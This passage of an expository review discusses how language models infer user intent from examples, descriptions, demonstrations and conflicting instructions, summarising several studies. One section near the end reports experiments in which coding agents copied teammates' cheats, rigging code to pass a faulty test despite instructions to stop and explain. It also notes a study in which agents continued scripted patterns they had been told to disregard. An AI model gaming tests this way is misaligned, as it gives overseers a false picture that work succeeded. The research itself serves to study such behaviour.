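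Δθ = θₙ − θ₁ and T = Σ |θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ|.

When a hand sweeps through 90° and stops, its net rotation (Δθ) and total rotation (T) are both 90°. If it sweeps out 90° and back, Δθ is 0° and T is 180°, which suggests a door that swings. The system stores the pace separately, so the user can later ask for a slower movement without changing its shape.

These numbers don't show what the movement is for, since the same arc could be a door opening or a bird's flight path. A language model infers the purpose from the words and the scene. As with the web page, the user's words identify the dimension and the demonstration supplies its value.

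El Alaoui and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, who had about three minutes each to recreate a moving door, a flock of birds and a flag. The targets appeared as translucent animations with no verbal description, so participants knew what they wanted but had to find their own words for it, like the teachers in the earlier games who couldn't see the shapes. They finished 47% of the tasks with speech alone, 69% when they could also point, and 89% when they could demonstrate movements and show sizes with two hands as well. The improvement was largest for the door, which 3 of the 12 finished with speech alone and all 12 finished with the full system.

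"Finished" here means the participant was satisfied. The results matched the targets somewhat more often with the full system. The flag's wave had the right shape in 9 of 12 attempts, compared with 5 of 12 for speech alone. But none of the fourteen accuracy measures showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests, and a study of 12 people could easily miss a real one. The full system's advantage over speech with pointing could also be due to chance (p = 0.125). Since the full system added both demonstrations and two-handed sizes, the study doesn't show how much the demonstrations contributed. The demonstrations also took some effort. Participants rated physical demand at 23 out of 100, compared with 3 for speech alone.

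Even with every option available, people demonstrated a movement in only 21% of their turns and pointed in 81%. They seem to have saved demonstrations for details that words didn't cover.

### Names that stand for many properties

A user can refer to a sample by a famous name instead of attaching it. "Bauhaus poster", after the German design school of the 1920s, can stand for plain lettering, primary colours, simple geometric shapes and no ornament.

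Naming a style can convey more than describing part of it, as a made-up calculation shows. Suppose a style settles ten choices, each with two options. If the model has a 95% chance of interpreting the name as the user does on each choice, it gets 0.5 choices wrong on average. If the user instead describes three of the choices, with the same 95% chance of being understood on each, the other seven are left to the model's defaults. If those defaults are right half the time, the model gets an average of 3 × 0.05 + 7 × 0.5 = 3.65 choices wrong. Naming the style therefore leads to fewer errors on average, although the chance of getting all ten choices right is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

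Real disagreements tend to come in clusters, though. If the model takes "Bauhaus" to mean the English rock band, nearly every choice will be wrong. A subtler failure occurs when the user and the model both take it to mean the design school but differ over which of its features the user wants. A user who admires its lettering may get an arrangement of red circles and yellow triangles. This is the swatch problem again, but it is harder to notice because the user's sample is in her memory and the model's is whatever it absorbed in training.

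*The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) studied how image models handle phrases tied to well-known images, and measured separately whether a model recognizes the reference and whether it copies the original. Some models mostly replicated the familiar picture, while others produced something new that was still recognizable. Someone who asks for a garden poster "like Hokusai" may want flat colours and firm outlines, but a model that tends to replicate may give her a copy of *The Great Wave*. Performance correlated with how often the reference appeared in the training data and how distinctive the wording was. The test set leans towards Western and English-language culture, so it can't show how far the results hold for references from elsewhere.

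Naming an author raises the same problem. "Write it like Hemingway" could be a request for short sentences or for writing about fishing. A supplied passage shows the model actual sentences, but it mixes the writer's style with the occasion. If the garden's secretary once wrote a stiff letter to the council, the secretary may always write that way or may have done so only because the letter was to the council. A second letter, to a friend, would help to separate the two. A well-known author's name is less tied to one occasion because it covers work on many subjects.

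Human readers may not recognize a name either. *ImageRAG* (2025) asked people which of two generated pictures better fitted a prompt. Some prompts named rare things the judges might never have heard of, so the researchers put a real photograph of the thing next to each of those pairs.

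## Do examples tell a language model more than a description does?

A user can paste in a letter or write "keep it short and warm", and either way a language model receives text and continues it. According to an influential theory, both are evidence of which task the user wants, out of the many the model learned in training, and the model answers accordingly. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed this account of in-context learning in 2021, and Tong and colleagues extend it to prompts that contain an instruction as well as examples.

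### One formula for both

Let z be the prompt, x the new input, y a possible answer and t a task. The theory is that the model's answers follow

p(y | z) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) p(t | z).

The model weights the answer each possible task would produce by that task's probability given the prompt. We can expect this because training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, and with unlimited data, the predictor with the lowest average penalty weights answers this way. Real models can only approximate this weighting.

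If the prompt has an instruction i and N examples, Bayes' rule gives

p(t | z) ∝ π(t) p(i | t) p(x₁, y₁ | t) ⋯ p(x_N, y_N | t),

leaving aside whatever the new input reveals about the task. Here π(t) is the probability of the task before the model reads anything.

In the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?", both examples fit the rules "capital" and "largest city". If the model initially gives "capital" four times the probability of "largest city", the examples leave those odds unchanged, and it answers Washington DC 80% of the time. If the prompt also includes Turkey → Istanbul, and the model allows a 1% chance that an example contains a mistake, Istanbul is 99 times as probable under "largest city" as under "capital". The odds become 99 to 4 in favour of "largest city", which is a probability of about 96%.

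The instruction is another factor. Suppose people who want the largest city are 100 times as likely to write "name the largest city" as people who want the capital. Then Turkey → Istanbul is about as strong evidence as the instruction. If each example favoured the right rule by only 2 to 1, it would take seven to outweigh the instruction (2⁷ = 128), and at 1.1 to 1 it would take 49. Pairs like Japan → Tokyo would never outweigh it, however many the user supplied, because Tokyo is both the capital and the largest city. So the theory doesn't rank examples above descriptions, or descriptions above examples, in general.

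Tong and colleagues prove that if the examples distinguish the right task from all the others on average, the error falls exponentially as the number of examples, N, grows, and the wording of the instruction matters less. In a later paper, they add that repeating one instruction beside every example provides no new evidence, because the user chose it only once, but that several independent paraphrases would provide some.

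Under this theory, no number of examples can raise the probability of a task that training set at zero, although a model may still perform the task by combining others it knows. The formula also treats examples as random draws from the task, so it doesn't account for the user's reasons for choosing them.

Some of the best evidence that models behave this way comes from experiments with numbers. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues showed models up to 49 points on an unknown curve and asked for the next value (*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026). They compared the answers with those of a Bayesian method that knew what kind of curve had produced the points. As the examples accumulated, the models' errors generally approached those of the Bayesian method, and they were well below those from copying the nearest example.

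The models' answers also looked most like those of a learner that expects jagged curves. This may be partly due to the measure, because a Bayesian learner that expected smooth curves produced the same pattern. Further training on smooth curves shifted the models' expectations. A user who supplies two or three examples relies heavily on such expectations, usually without knowing what they are.

### When the examples don't settle the rule

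Tong and colleagues tested how much the choice of examples matters. In one task, the prompt paired countries with sports, and the model had to name the sport for a new country. In the other, it had to name a person associated with a company, such as its founder. For each task they prepared ten "identifying" pairs, which point strongly to one rule, and ten "ambiguous" pairs, which several rules could explain. They drew two, four or eight pairs at random for each prompt. The table shows how often two Qwen models, with 235 billion and 30 billion parameters, gave the expected answer.

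| Task and model | Examples | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, 235B | Ambiguous | 27% | 27% | 20% |
| | Identifying | 42% | 54% | 60% |
| Sport, 30B | Ambiguous | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| | Identifying | 18% | 41% | 56% |
| Person, 235B | Ambiguous | 71% | 71% | 65% |
| | Identifying | 94% | 93% | 85% |
| Person, 30B | Ambiguous | 74% | 78% | 82% |
| | Identifying | 91% | 95% | 99% |

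Two identifying examples worked better than eight ambiguous ones in every case, though only narrowly for the smaller model on sports. The sport results fit the formula well. Identifying examples became more useful as they accumulated, while extra ambiguous ones added little or nothing. The person results fit less well because the larger model got worse with eight examples of either kind, which the formula doesn't explain.

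Some of the errors with ambiguous examples may have been reasonable answers. The test accepted only one sport per country, so a model that followed another rule consistent with every example still scored zero. The prompts never stated the rule, so the experiment didn't test whether "Name the national sport" would have worked as well as eight identifying examples.

When examples fit more than one rule, a model tends to favor some rules over others. In 2023 Chenglei Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, then tested the models on cases where the features disagreed. The models relied much more on sentiment than on surface features such as punctuation. An instruction could change which feature they used, but strong biases were hard to overcome. If someone pastes in three cheerful letters because she likes their punctuation, the model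 may copy the cheerfulness instead.

### Putting a concept into words for a model

A description works only if the model understands the words as the user does. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can convey a concept to one another. They used 1,270 criteria for judging eight kinds of text, including jokes, stories, news homepages and patents. One criterion was whether a joke ends with a surprise.

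Their method resembles a sorting game. The woman with the community garden might use a definition to sort her letters into "warm" and "not warm". A helper who hasn't seen the definition looks at 30 sorted letters and writes down the rule she seems to be using. She then sorts new letters twice, once by her definition and once by the helper's rule. If the two sortings match, the helper has understood the concept. In the experiment, one language model (the transmitter) did the sorting and another (the receiver) wrote the rule.

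Spangher and colleagues scored the match by mutual information, which measures in bits how much one sorting reveals about the other. If half the letters are warm and the two sortings agree on a fraction a of them, the score is

I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

This is 0 bits when a is 50%, the level expected by chance, and 1 bit when the sortings agree on everything. At 62% agreement it is only about 0.04 bits, and most of the scores below are about that low.

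The score measures whether two models share a rule, but no person takes part in this loop, so the rule may not be the one a person meant. For example, a transmitter that treats every long letter as warm could score very well. Where human labels existed, though, prompts with higher scores tended to match those labels better, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.68.

A concept might also fail to get across just because the definition is badly worded. To reduce that risk, the researchers built prompts from short fragments such as "no filler words", keeping the ones that helped. They estimated how many useful fragments they had missed with a formula that ecologists use to count unseen species. If a search finds S fragments, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimated total is

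S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)).

If the search has found 100 fragments, 20 of them only once and 9 of them twice, at least 19 more probably remain. The search can't find improvements that don't break into fragments, such as a change of tone.

The researchers ran every pairing of 14 models, ranging from 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, and plotted how well each criterion came across as the models became more capable. For comparison, they used simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. The criteria fell into three groups.

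| Pattern as models improve | Criteria | Especially common in the group | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still rising | 884 | Structure of a whole text, checkable standards | Coherent worldbuilding |
| Reaches the level of the simple rules | 321 | Patterns within a short passage | Set-up and punchline |
| Levels off below it ("bounded") | 65 | Identity and social groups | Parody |

So about 95% of the criteria were either conveyed well or still rising. "Still rising" only means that a straight line fitted the results better than a curve that flattens out, so some of the 884 may level off later. The size of the bounded group is also uncertain, since two other ways of measuring the models' capability gave 12 and 273 bounded criteria instead of 65. But the original 65 don't seem to be a problem only for small, old models, since GPT-5.6 also stayed below the level of the simple rules on all of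 them.

People often do agree about the bounded concepts. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and agreement was moderate or high for 28 of those 37 (76%). For example, trained coders largely agreed on which television scenes contained parody. But among 679 of the other criteria, people agreed poorly on 53%, including how funny a joke is. Trained people may agree partly because they share a culture and have practised on the same cases, so their agreement doesn't quite show that words can convey the concept. Still, the limit seems to depend on who is reading, as one would expect if a description relies on common ground.

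The amount of description needed also depends on the reader. For the criterion "verbal economy and clarity", a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did as well with the name alone as an 8-billion-parameter one did with the name and a definition. A 3-billion-parameter model needed the name, a definition and an explanation. This is only one example, but it resembles what happened with the tangram players, who could say "the ice skater" once they had enough in common.

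### Four examples on top of a definition

Spangher and colleagues expected examples to help with concepts that are hard to define. They gave the transmitter a definition plus four real texts, two that met the criterion and two that didn't. Recovery rose by an average of 0.006 bits across Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-70B. For Llama-70B, it rose from 0.043 to 0.050 bits. If the labels were evenly split, that would mean agreement rose from about 62% to 63%. Recovery fell slightly with the smaller Qwen and Llama models.

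The paper's main text describes the 449 criteria in this test as bounded, but the appendix shows that only 65 were. Another 152 had reached the level of the simple rules, and 232 were still rising. The gain was about the same in all three groups, so the examples did not help more with the concepts that are hardest to convey. The researchers also tried nine other ways of choosing or writing examples, and none clearly beat arbitrary examples with the same kind of label.

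This seems to contradict the sport experiment, where the choice of examples made a large difference. The results probably differ because of where the labels came from. In the sport experiment, the examples included correct answers that the model couldn't have got from the rest of the prompt. Here, the transmitter labelled the four texts itself, using only the definition. If it had taken "warm" to mean "uses exclamation marks", its examples would have repeated the mistake. A person's own examples can correct a misreading of the definition, but this test didn't measure that benefit.

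Spangher and colleagues ran one test with true labels. They took 12 authors from the humour site McSweeney's and asked models whether each of 40 other pieces was by the same author. Some prompts contained six pieces by the author and six by other people. Others contained a description of the author's voice, up to 150 words long, written by a language model that had read the author's work.

For the four models with 14 billion or more parameters, the pieces beat the description by between 5 and 7 percentage points. For the five smaller models, the pieces ranged from 8 points worse to no different. The researchers had decided in advance to pool the two largest models from each of two families, a group that included one of the smaller models. The pooled gain was 2 points, short of their 5-point threshold. With only 12 authors, the test is at most weak evidence that the pieces work better than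 the description for larger models. But it is closer than the other tests to a request to write like a particular person, and most users would struggle to write a description as good as the one the models received.

### Does a rule in words lose something?

One objection to the main experiment is that the receiver has to write a rule, so anything that examples convey but words don't is lost at that step. A helper might recognise a warm letter and still be unable to say what makes it warm.

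Spangher and colleagues tested this by letting the receiver return labelled texts instead of a rule. The receiver saw the same 30 texts as before and returned either four of them or all 30. The model then sorted new texts using only the returned texts. The table shows recovery in bits.

| What the receiver passed on | Qwen2.5-14B, all criteria | Qwen2.5-14B, bounded | Llama-70B, all criteria | Llama-70B, bounded |
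|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule in words | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.076 |
| Four labelled texts | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| All 30 labelled texts | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.056 |

The rule did best in every column. The receiver had written it from those same 30 texts, so putting the concept into words doesn't seem to have lost anything the models could have used. That answers the objection for these two models, though a reader who learns more from examples might do better with the texts.

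A different kind of task gives the opposite result. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) invented 48 rules about objects with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. A rule might require three particular attributes to take certain values and ignore the rest. Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters received 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to rule out every other rule of the same form. They then classified 67% to 83% of new objects correctly, but only 50% to 63% when they had to state the rule and then apply it, where 50% is chance.

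The models usually stated rules that were too elaborate. On average, they listed about seven attributes as relevant, which is nearly all of them. Asking the models to reason step by step or revise their answers didn't reliably help, but training did. A smaller model learned to state 97% of the rules correctly and got better at classifying new objects.

So a model can sometimes use examples better than it can explain them. The two studies' results may differ because of vocabulary. Many of Spangher's criteria have ordinary names, so a receiver that recognises a parody can write "parody", whereas the model has to build each of Liu's unnamed rules from its parts. Vocabulary also mattered in the colour-and-shape games, where telling worked only for teachers who had words for the features.

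Liu and colleagues also gave the models parts of the rule along with the examples. From examples alone, the models recovered the whole rule at most 6% of the time. They recovered it 81% to 100% of the time when the researchers named the relevant attributes and the values that counted, and, where it mattered, how many conditions had to be met. That is close to giving the answer away, but these models still got much more from a few words than from 200 examples that, in principle, contained the same information. Naming only the attributes was enough for many rules in which every condition had to hold, but for almost none of the others.

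### What the examples do convey

Examples in a prompt can help even if they don't convey the rule. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones often reduced performance only slightly. The examples still showed what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and what format to use, and that was often enough for a task the model had already learned.

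In later results, labels matter more, at least for some models. Spangher and colleagues had transmitters write their own examples and then swapped the headings, so that texts satisfying the criterion were labeled as not satisfying it. The swap reduced the information recovered by Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-70B by 0.012 and 0.013 bits, about a third of what they recovered from the definition alone. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters lost almost nothing, but they had recovered very little to begin with.

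Even for the larger models, much of the benefit of examples doesn't depend on correct labels. Llama-70B recovered 0.030 bits when the receiver passed on four texts in place of a rule, and still recovered 0.025 after the researchers scrambled the labels. The texts alone presumably indicated what kind of judgement the task involved.

Examples can also show a model how strict to be. Given only a definition, Llama-70B answered "no" to every text for 121 of the 449 criteria. With four real examples, that number fell to 92. This fits the earlier finding that examples convey matters of degree well. If a model searches the garden's files for warm letters and finds none, a couple of letters that count as warm may help more than a longer definition of warmth.

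Examples that show a method work differently from other kinds, because the model has to find a new rule each time. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave models small fictional worlds with some facts missing and asked for the simplest rules that explained a set of observations. A model might be told that several animals are cute and have to infer that all cats are cute. Some prompts included eight solved problems with the reasoning written out.

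Solved problems as complex as the test question improved the answers to harder questions, but simple ones made no significant difference. The examples also introduced a new mistake, because models sometimes put names from the solved problems into their answers. Like the textile shop, they copied a feature that was there only by accident.

Written-out steps can even make a model perform worse. Tong and colleagues asked a small Llama model to add seven-digit numbers, with examples that split the sum into parts. The examples helped a lot when the parts were sums the model had already mastered. When the examples split the sum in an unfamiliar way, the model did worse than when shown no steps, and more examples made it worse still. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers had trained the model on the first method and not the second.

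Models that reason at length before answering may need such examples less. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that examples in the prompt consistently lowered the performance of its R1 reasoning model, and it advised users to describe the problem and the output format instead. But R1 is now an old model, and Anthropic's current guide still lists examples as a useful technique. Reasoning models can still have difficulty choosing among rules. When Sun and Saparov prompted GPT-5.4 and o3 to reason without giving them solved problems, the models explained nearly all the observations in simple worlds but found the simplest explanation noticeably less often.

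## What does a model do when examples and instructions disagree?

A user may ask for short rules and then paste in three long ones, or change an instruction and forget to change the examples below it. If the instruction and the examples are both evidence about the task, as in the Bayesian account, the stronger evidence should decide the answer. Tong and colleagues consider prompts like this one:

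Please subtract the two numbers. 1, 2 → 3; 4, 5 → 9; 6, 7 → ?

The instruction calls for −1, but the examples call for 13. Let t* be the task that produced the examples, which here is addition. For consistent examples of distinguishable tasks, Tong and colleagues' exponential limit on the error is, with high probability and for a large enough number of examples N,

|p(y | z) − p(y | x, t*)| ≤ β e^(−αN).

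The left side compares the probability of an answer y given the whole prompt z with its probability given that the task is t*. The number α measures how well each example separates t* from the closest alternative, and β covers everything that doesn't grow with N, including the instruction. Swapping one instruction for another therefore changes the probability of an answer by at most 2β e^(−αN).

The instruction shifts the odds only once, but each new example multiplies them again. Suppose the instruction "subtract" favours subtraction by 1,000 to 1, and each example of a correct sum favours addition by 10 to 1. The odds are then even after three examples and 100 to 1 in favour of addition after five.

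A wrong instruction repeated in every example, such as the minus sign in "1−2 → 3; 4−5 → 9", also counts as evidence against addition only once. The guarantee fails when each example has a different wrong instruction, as in "1−2 → 3; product(4,5) → 9", because each new example's instruction adds evidence against addition while its numbers add evidence for it.

If the odds stay the same but the labels rotate through subtraction, multiplication and remainders, the evidence from the sums and the labels cancels out. After N examples, the sums favour addition over subtraction by 10^N to 1. A third of the labels favour subtraction by 1,000 to 1 each, so together they favour it by 1,000^(N/3) to 1, which is also 10^N to 1. The same happens with multiplication and remainders, so addition has a probability of one quarter after both 3 examples and 300. If each label favoured its operation by only 100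 to 1, addition would eventually win, but more slowly.

Tong and colleagues first described this case as a failure to converge. They had proved that their upper limit on the error stops shrinking, which doesn't show that the error itself stops shrinking. In their later paper, they say that convergence is possible if the evidence from the examples grows faster than the penalty from the labels. The same condition applies to a correct label with a few scattered typos.

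They also tried this on Qwen3-235B with one addition problem and between 1 and 50 examples. When every example had × in place of +, the probabilities of the correct digits changed a lot at first and then settled. When the signs were a random mix of ×, / and −, the probabilities still fluctuated when there were many examples. These results fit the theory, but they come from only one problem and one model.

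The theorem assumes that t*, the task that produced the examples, is the task the user wants. If the user wants subtraction but has pasted in the wrong column of answers, the model will converge on the wrong task just as quickly.

### One bad example among eight

By the same arithmetic, a single wrong example should hardly matter. If each example shifts the odds by a factor of 10, seven right examples and one wrong one still favour the right rule by a million to one.

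A single wrong example can make small models much less accurate. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One task was to work out an arithmetic operation from examples, and the other was to learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". The models did well with correct examples and no better than chance without any. Corrupting one example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, and by as much as 58 in the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when there were seven correct examples to one wrong one.

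In the arithmetic task, when the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer usually followed the bad example's operation (81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B). The damage also depended on where the bad example appeared in the list, although the order of independent examples makes no difference in the Bayesian formula.

Jiao and colleagues found signs of both rules in the models' middle layers, while confidence in an answer appeared only in the late layers. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the prompt to another, improved performance by more than 10%. So the models seem to struggle partly because they give too much weight to certain positions in the prompt.

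### An instruction against fifty replies

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested models on conversations where an instruction conflicted with the pattern of the assistant's earlier replies. In the simplest version, a user asks the model to answer every question with "USA" and then asks a series of factual questions. The researchers scripted the first 1 to 50 replies as "EU", and the model then had to answer a new question itself. Other versions set Russian translations against French ones, JavaScript against Python, or a casual style against a formal one.

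The table shows how often some of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over twelve conversation lengths.

| Model | Fixed reply, such as "USA" | Varied replies, such as translations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
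| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

With a fixed reply, four of the models followed the instruction no more than half the time after one scripted turn. Scores on a hard science test didn't predict which models would keep following the instruction. Training made some difference. A version of OLMo 3.1 trained only to imitate good answers followed the varied instructions 4% of the time. After its developers also trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, that rose to 22%.

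Most models did better with varied replies. This could be because they had to read each question to translate it, or because the scripted replies weren't all the same. Camassa and Shiller tested the two explanations separately on three of the models. In one test, the model had to label each question "science" or "humanities", while every scripted reply was "economics". This required reading the question, but GPT-5.2 followed the instruction only 17% of the time. In another test, the model had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals, while the scripted replies were about geography, or the reverse. GPT-5.2 followed these instructions 94% and 79% of the time.

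Gemma-3 27B showed a smaller difference in the same direction, so variety seems to help. A model can continue a run of identical replies just by copying the last one. But Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, following the instruction 93% of the time when labelling questions and 51% to 73% of the time when writing about animals or geography.

Models were also more likely to follow an instruction when its content was helpful or true. On average, they obeyed an instruction to keep saying "I love being helpful" 32% of the time when the scripted replies said "I hate being helpful", but only 18% of the time when the two statements were swapped. They also followed "the earth is round" more often than "the earth is flat". The difference was largest for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed the helpful or true instructions 87% of the time and the others 6%, so its 49% average is misleading. Training had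 given it a strong prior, in the Bayesian sense, so it mostly gave the helpful or true reply, whether that came from the instruction or the script.

This tendency was less consistent in longer replies that had to express a liking or dislike for being helpful. The average gap there was only 4 points, and Kimi K2 was 51 points more likely to follow the instruction to express dislike.

Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without reasoning before answering, and both did better with it. With varied replies, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4 70B's from 4% to 60%. With fixed replies, it raised Hermes's score from 2% to 68%. In one case, though, Hermes wrote in its reasoning that it should and would say "USA", then answered "EU".

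When asked, models did not reliably predict whether they would follow the examples or the instruction. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time but followed it 93% of the time. Asking could also change the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the fixed-reply instruction 41% of the time normally and 14% of the time after making a prediction.

These models are now old, and leading models usually reason before answering, so they may do much better on the same test.

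### Copying an answer or finding the rule

A model that switches to the pattern may have inferred a new task, or it may just be repeating nearby text. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed prompts in which following the rule and copying a nearby example give different answers. About a third of the 17 models preferred the copied answer, a few had no clear preference, and the rest preferred the one that followed the rule. Models that preferred the rule also tended to be more accurate.

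Copying a pattern from the examples can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the examples and the instruction agree. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes tests in which every example had the same answer, or the answers ran 1, 2, 3, but the right answer to the final question broke the pattern. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model strongly tended to continue the pattern, and on a letter-counting task it was almost always wrong at every stage of its initial training. The 32-billion-parameter version did the actual task more often, though it sometimes suddenly lost this ability during training. A user who gives examples to a small model should therefore check that they don't all have the same answer.

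Copying alone doesn't easily explain how one sentence can change the effect of an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, using 870 pairings of 30 words. For example, the model might be told to read "letter" as "mouse" and then have to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Averaged over all the pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the normal word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

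The researchers then added a sentence between the instruction and the question, without saying what it was for. If the sentence used the substitute as instructed, as in "The letter eats crumbs", the model's preference barely changed. If it was an ordinary sentence, "The mouse eats crumbs", the model went back to preferring "mouse". A sentence that swapped the words in the opposite direction also reversed the model's preference. Without an instruction, the same sentences had little effect.

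So the model's answer depended on how the sentence related to the instruction. That looks like inference, but Goworek and Dubossarsky can't rule out simpler causes, such as a word becoming more likely because it has just appeared. They also tested only one model.

### A teammate's cheat as an example

A model can learn from examples that nobody meant to give it. AI agents that work in teams, for instance, can often see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when some of that work breaks the rules. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

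Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated by making their code pass the faulty test. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected" according to the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the experiment where Vaid checked, the cheating agents had all written their own code, so they had picked up the idea and not just the text.

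Vaid considers two explanations. The agent may treat the label as permission to cheat, because it shows that the system tolerates cheating. Or the agent may take its method from the cheat, because that is the only passing code it can see.

Several results support the idea that agents cheat because they think it is permitted. Among lone agents with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance of their teammate's cheat and penalized the teammate. Agents also cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, although such reasoning doesn't always give the real cause.

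But permission can't fully explain the copying, because most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer judged the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. When the labels were removed but the sentence about acceptance was kept, the number of agents that copied fell only from 81 to 74 out of 84. Agents may copy a cheat because it works and they have seen every honest attempt fail.

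When the record had no labels, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

The cheating carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%), as one would expect if the effect depends mainly on what is in the prompt.

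Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

The response also depends on the model. One accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The ranking of models may not hold for other kinds of cheating. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied teammates' cheats, Claude Opus 5 did so much less, and GPT-5.5 hardly ever did.

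### Is it a mistake to follow the pattern?

People also revise an instruction in light of what comes after it. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's example, someone says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left, so the listener probably won't turn it on.

By similar reasoning, a user who asks for Russian, repeatedly gets French and never objects may be happy with French. Letting a conversation continue can count as acceptance, as it did with the tangram players. In one reasoning trace, after 43 scripted French translations, Hermes concluded that the user had probably meant French and that the instruction was a mistake.

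The user didn't write the French replies, so apart from the instruction, the only evidence of what they want is that they didn't complain. Suppose a user who wants Russian lets a French reply pass with probability s, while one who wants French always does. Each uncorrected reply then multiplies the odds in favour of French by 1/s. If the instruction favours Russian by 1,000 to 1 and s is 0.8, it takes 31 replies before French becomes more likely. If nobody is reading the replies, s is 1, and no number of replies makes French more likely. With the same 1,000 to 1 odds, a model that switches to French after one reply is acting as if fewer than one in a thousand users who want Russian would let a French reply pass.

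So a late switch can be reasonable, but many switches in Camassa and Shiller's experiment came too early for this explanation. They also tested six models with an instruction that said the earlier replies would be scripted. If the models had been treating those replies as evidence about the user, this warning should have left them with only the instruction to follow. Five of the six followed it more often, but Gemma-3 12B rose only from 14% to 54%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 37% to 46%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 7% to 11%. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. The samples were small, and the average improvement could be due to chance. Still, most of these models continued a pattern they had been told to disregard.

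In Vaid's teams, the record was good evidence of what the tests would accept. It was much weaker evidence that whoever wrote the rule no longer meant it, because an automatic check had applied the labels. The rule also said what to do if the task was impossible as specified. An agent that copies the cheat mistakes what passes the tests for what the person wants. Attribution made only a modest difference. All 84 agents copied the cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 did when it was presented as their own earlier attempt.

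Models have trouble keeping track of authority even when the conflict is between two instructions. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models on conflicting instructions, such as different ways of capitalizing field names. When two conflicting instructions were in one message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When the instructions were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time.

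The operator, who sets up the assistant, normally gives instructions in a system message, which is supposed to outrank the user's messages. But for every model Laddha and colleagues tested, in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy prevailed less often when it came first in the system message than when the same text came first in a labelled user message.

A model that can't tell which instruction or example to follow could say so, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it reported the faulty test. The open models rarely did. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of their replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged, so the user would usually have had no sign of a conflict.

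## Can a machine read a goal off demonstrations?

An agent that copies a teammate's cheat picks up a behaviour without learning what anyone wanted it to achieve. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine watches someone act and tries to infer their goal, expressed as a reward function. If a robot has learned that a person wanted a cup, it can plan a new movement when the cup is on another shelf, whereas a robot that has only memorised how the person's arm moved will miss it.

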